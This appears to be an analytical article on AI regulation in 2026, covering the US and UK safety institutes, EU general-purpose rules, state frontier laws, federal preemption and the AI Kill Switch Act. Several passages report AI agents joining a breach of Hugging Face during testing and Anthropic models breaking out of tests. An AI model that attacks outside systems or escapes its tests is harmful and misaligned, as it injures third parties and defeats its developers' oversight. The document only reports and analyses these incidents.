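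The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, has survived in a weaker form. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 to give it a legal basis, but Congress passed neither. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that September it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). It had $10 million a year and no permanent head. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its findings on model safety, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

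Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and money. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening as long as the centre doesn't publish.

Britain's equivalent has done better. The Conservative government founded it in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. No statute protects the British institute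 either. It may have lasted because it gives ministers expert advice and cannot compel companies to do anything, so neither party had much reason to close it.

The Labour government has not yet introduced the AI law it promised. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim more vaguely. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. When Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in September 2026, the government still had none of its own. The promise remains useful to campaigners, who can ask ministers to keep it.

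The EU's rules for general-purpose models show the most signs of lasting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any such rules. In April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and would add rules for very powerful models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules for all general-purpose models. It also required developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

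The pause letter deserves some credit for this, though ChatGPT had already exposed the gap in the act, and legislators had a bill in progress to which they could add the new rules. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to judge enforcement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, but not those on general-purpose models. Repealing the general-purpose duties would take the agreement of Parliament and the member states, who needed more than two and a half years to agree on the act.

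| Response | Statute? | Money and enforcement | Change of government | Copied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | No | Commerce Department, under a 1950 law | Revoked on Trump's first day | Its threshold is in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
| US institute, 2023 | No | $10 million a year, no enforcement powers | Survived, with two new names | Several countries have similar institutes |
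| UK institute, 2023 | No | About $80 million a year, no enforcement powers | Survived, with one new name | Several countries have similar institutes |
| UK frontier bill, promised 2024 | No | None | Not tested | No |
| EU general-purpose rules, agreed 2023 | Yes | Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Survived the 2024 European elections | Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same 10<sup>25</sup> figure |
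| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | New governor in January 2027 | New York's final text is close to it |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | Nobody can enforce it in court | Not tested | No |

### How secure the state laws are

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are statutes, which makes them harder to undo than anything the US government did in 2023. But a statute can still be replaced before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It was not a frontier law, but technology companies fought it in much the same way. The legislature first postponed it. Then Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly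 on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The case points to a weakness in disclosure laws, since a company can lower its risk of violating them by promising less in its framework.

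In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and another "for real". If the document the state can enforce is the weaker of the two, the law adds little to what the company already does, though Anthropic could reply that a legal filing and an internal policy serve different purposes.

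New York's law has no enforcement record because it takes effect in January 2027, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce it. Gavin Newsom's final term ends the same month, bringing the first change of governor since California enacted its law.

More states may pass frontier AI laws. All three existing ones came from states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that the party took full control of six more states in November. In Utah, Doug Fiefia plans to bring back his bill in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, despite a May 2026 veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. But of the 1,134 state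 AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025, 131 became law, and few of those dealt with frontier models.

Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, argues for a single national rule because states define AI products differently and sometimes impose conflicting duties, such as requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. He says small businesses would bear the heaviest costs. CCIA estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group assumes would come from faster AI adoption.

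No federal attempt to override state laws has yet become a statute. Besides the December 2025 order, the White House published a framework in March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC says the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court has yet ruled on the theory, but Colorado changed its law, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make states change theirs.

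The FRONTIER Act is the greater threat to the state laws, because an act of Congress can certainly override them. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53. The bill would not affect generally applicable law, state procurement or protections for minors.

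Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since turned against that clause. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override state laws that protect people less and leave stronger ones in place. Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, and she had not published the full text by the end of November. If Congress passed the floor, California could still add to its law, and states that passed no law of their own would get a federal minimum.

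### The Kill Switch Act's gap

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken part in the breach of Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to write rules on shutdown mechanisms. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

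As introduced, the bill would not have applied to the breach. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's test of their hacking skills. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model that started the breach.

The bill's coverage test may leave another gap. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company offering one must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. New models have no earnings from the previous year, so unless regulators treated them as versions of older products, the most capable models could escape the rules in the months after release, when developers know least about how they behave in use.

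Exempting tests is sensible because developers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose to learn about it, and they might test less if they had to report every result to Homeland Security. The sponsors could keep the exemption and still cover the breach by requiring developers to report any test that harms somebody outside it. SB 53 similarly makes a model's deception of its own developer reportable only outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to California under that law.

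Lieu and Moran may not have written the bill in two days. Lieu had called for AI regulation since January 2023 and may well have had a draft already. In that case, the breach gave him an occasion to introduce a text written for a different problem, a commercial product that goes wrong. If he did write it after the disclosure, he had no time to learn what had happened, because METR's investigation didn't come out until 26 August. Either way, the exemption looks more like an oversight than a choice. The bill is also hard to call an overreaction in Maor's sense, because it would have done nothing about the event its supporters cite for it.

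A committee could fix this when it marks up the bill. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, on 18 November, so he will be in a much better position to get the bill a vote in the new Congress than he was in July.

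### Congress from October to December

By 4 December several AI bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, but AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override state laws or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. The White House had set up what it called a Super Intelligence Force and asked Trump's science advisers to report on AI risks, but neither step places a legal duty on any company.

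The FRONTIER Act had five cosponsors on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, and 11 by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring. This is the best numerical evidence that the warnings won support for a particular bill, especially as the House was away for six of those weeks. But the breach and the election campaign could also have persuaded the new cosponsors, and 11 is a small number in a House of 435.

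Another 26 members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, with Moran, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia as co-chairs. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in Congress. The founders cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken out of tests, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). Seven of the founders are Republicans, which Smalley calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to gather developers, officials and independent experts to work out why.

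A caucus is weak because it has no budget of its own and cannot send a bill to the floor. In the previous Congress, the House had a bipartisan AI task force with 24 members. Its chair, Jay Obernolte, and its co-chair, Lieu, combined more than 20 earlier proposals into a single bill in April 2026, but no committee had marked it up by late November. The surge of interest in 2023 and 2024 had produced a list of agreed ideas, but Congress did not act on them.

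A committee with its own staff would be a stronger sign of lasting attention. Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats expect to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one.

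Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her changes could win over Democrats who disliked the original bill's effect on state laws, but may lose Republicans the bill needs.

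The midterms changed who controls the agenda, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and 259 House seats, so they need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks that 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy want action, but that an override would be hard without weakening the rules. He is more hopeful about measures that both parties already support, such as whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and about attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

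The new Congress will also include Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047. Wiener's programme for Washington includes independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections, and he will have a two-year term to press for it.

The AI measures that advanced furthest that autumn concerned electricity and chips. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on construction permits that would also direct federal regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That month, a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset drew attention to the company's chip sales to China. Both Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Attention to AI lasted past September,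 but much of it moved to subjects Hinton and Coxon hadn't raised.

### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, 11 weeks after his first essay on what companies should do, Amodei (2026) set out what the law should require in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed, and said that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

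Amodei's second essay was far more useful to a legislator than his September essay, but much of what it proposed already had a sponsor. Trahan had released her floor 11 days earlier, and reports of her rules on recursive self-improvement came out in the same month. By 18 November Representative Ro Khanna of California was planning a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Amodei may have influenced these politicians through his earlier statements or his company's lobbyists, but this essay cannot have given them the ideas. It could still help them by weakening the argument that such rules are unworkable, since the head of a leading developer now says he wants them.

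Anthropic adopted weaker forms of some of the measures itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's own waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits longer than its competitors falls behind them. This is a fair argument for a law, and also a reason to doubt that voluntary limits will last. thezvi writes that evaluators already get less than the "employee-like access" promised in September, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

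Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly agreed with the September essay. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the second essay met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Greg Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and pointed to the ban he and Bernie Sanders had proposed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could give risky development official backing.

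Charlie Bullock, policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock suspected that the company wanted as little democratic oversight as possible, and did not believe its explanation that supporting the draft had been a mistake. He proposed that somebody write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
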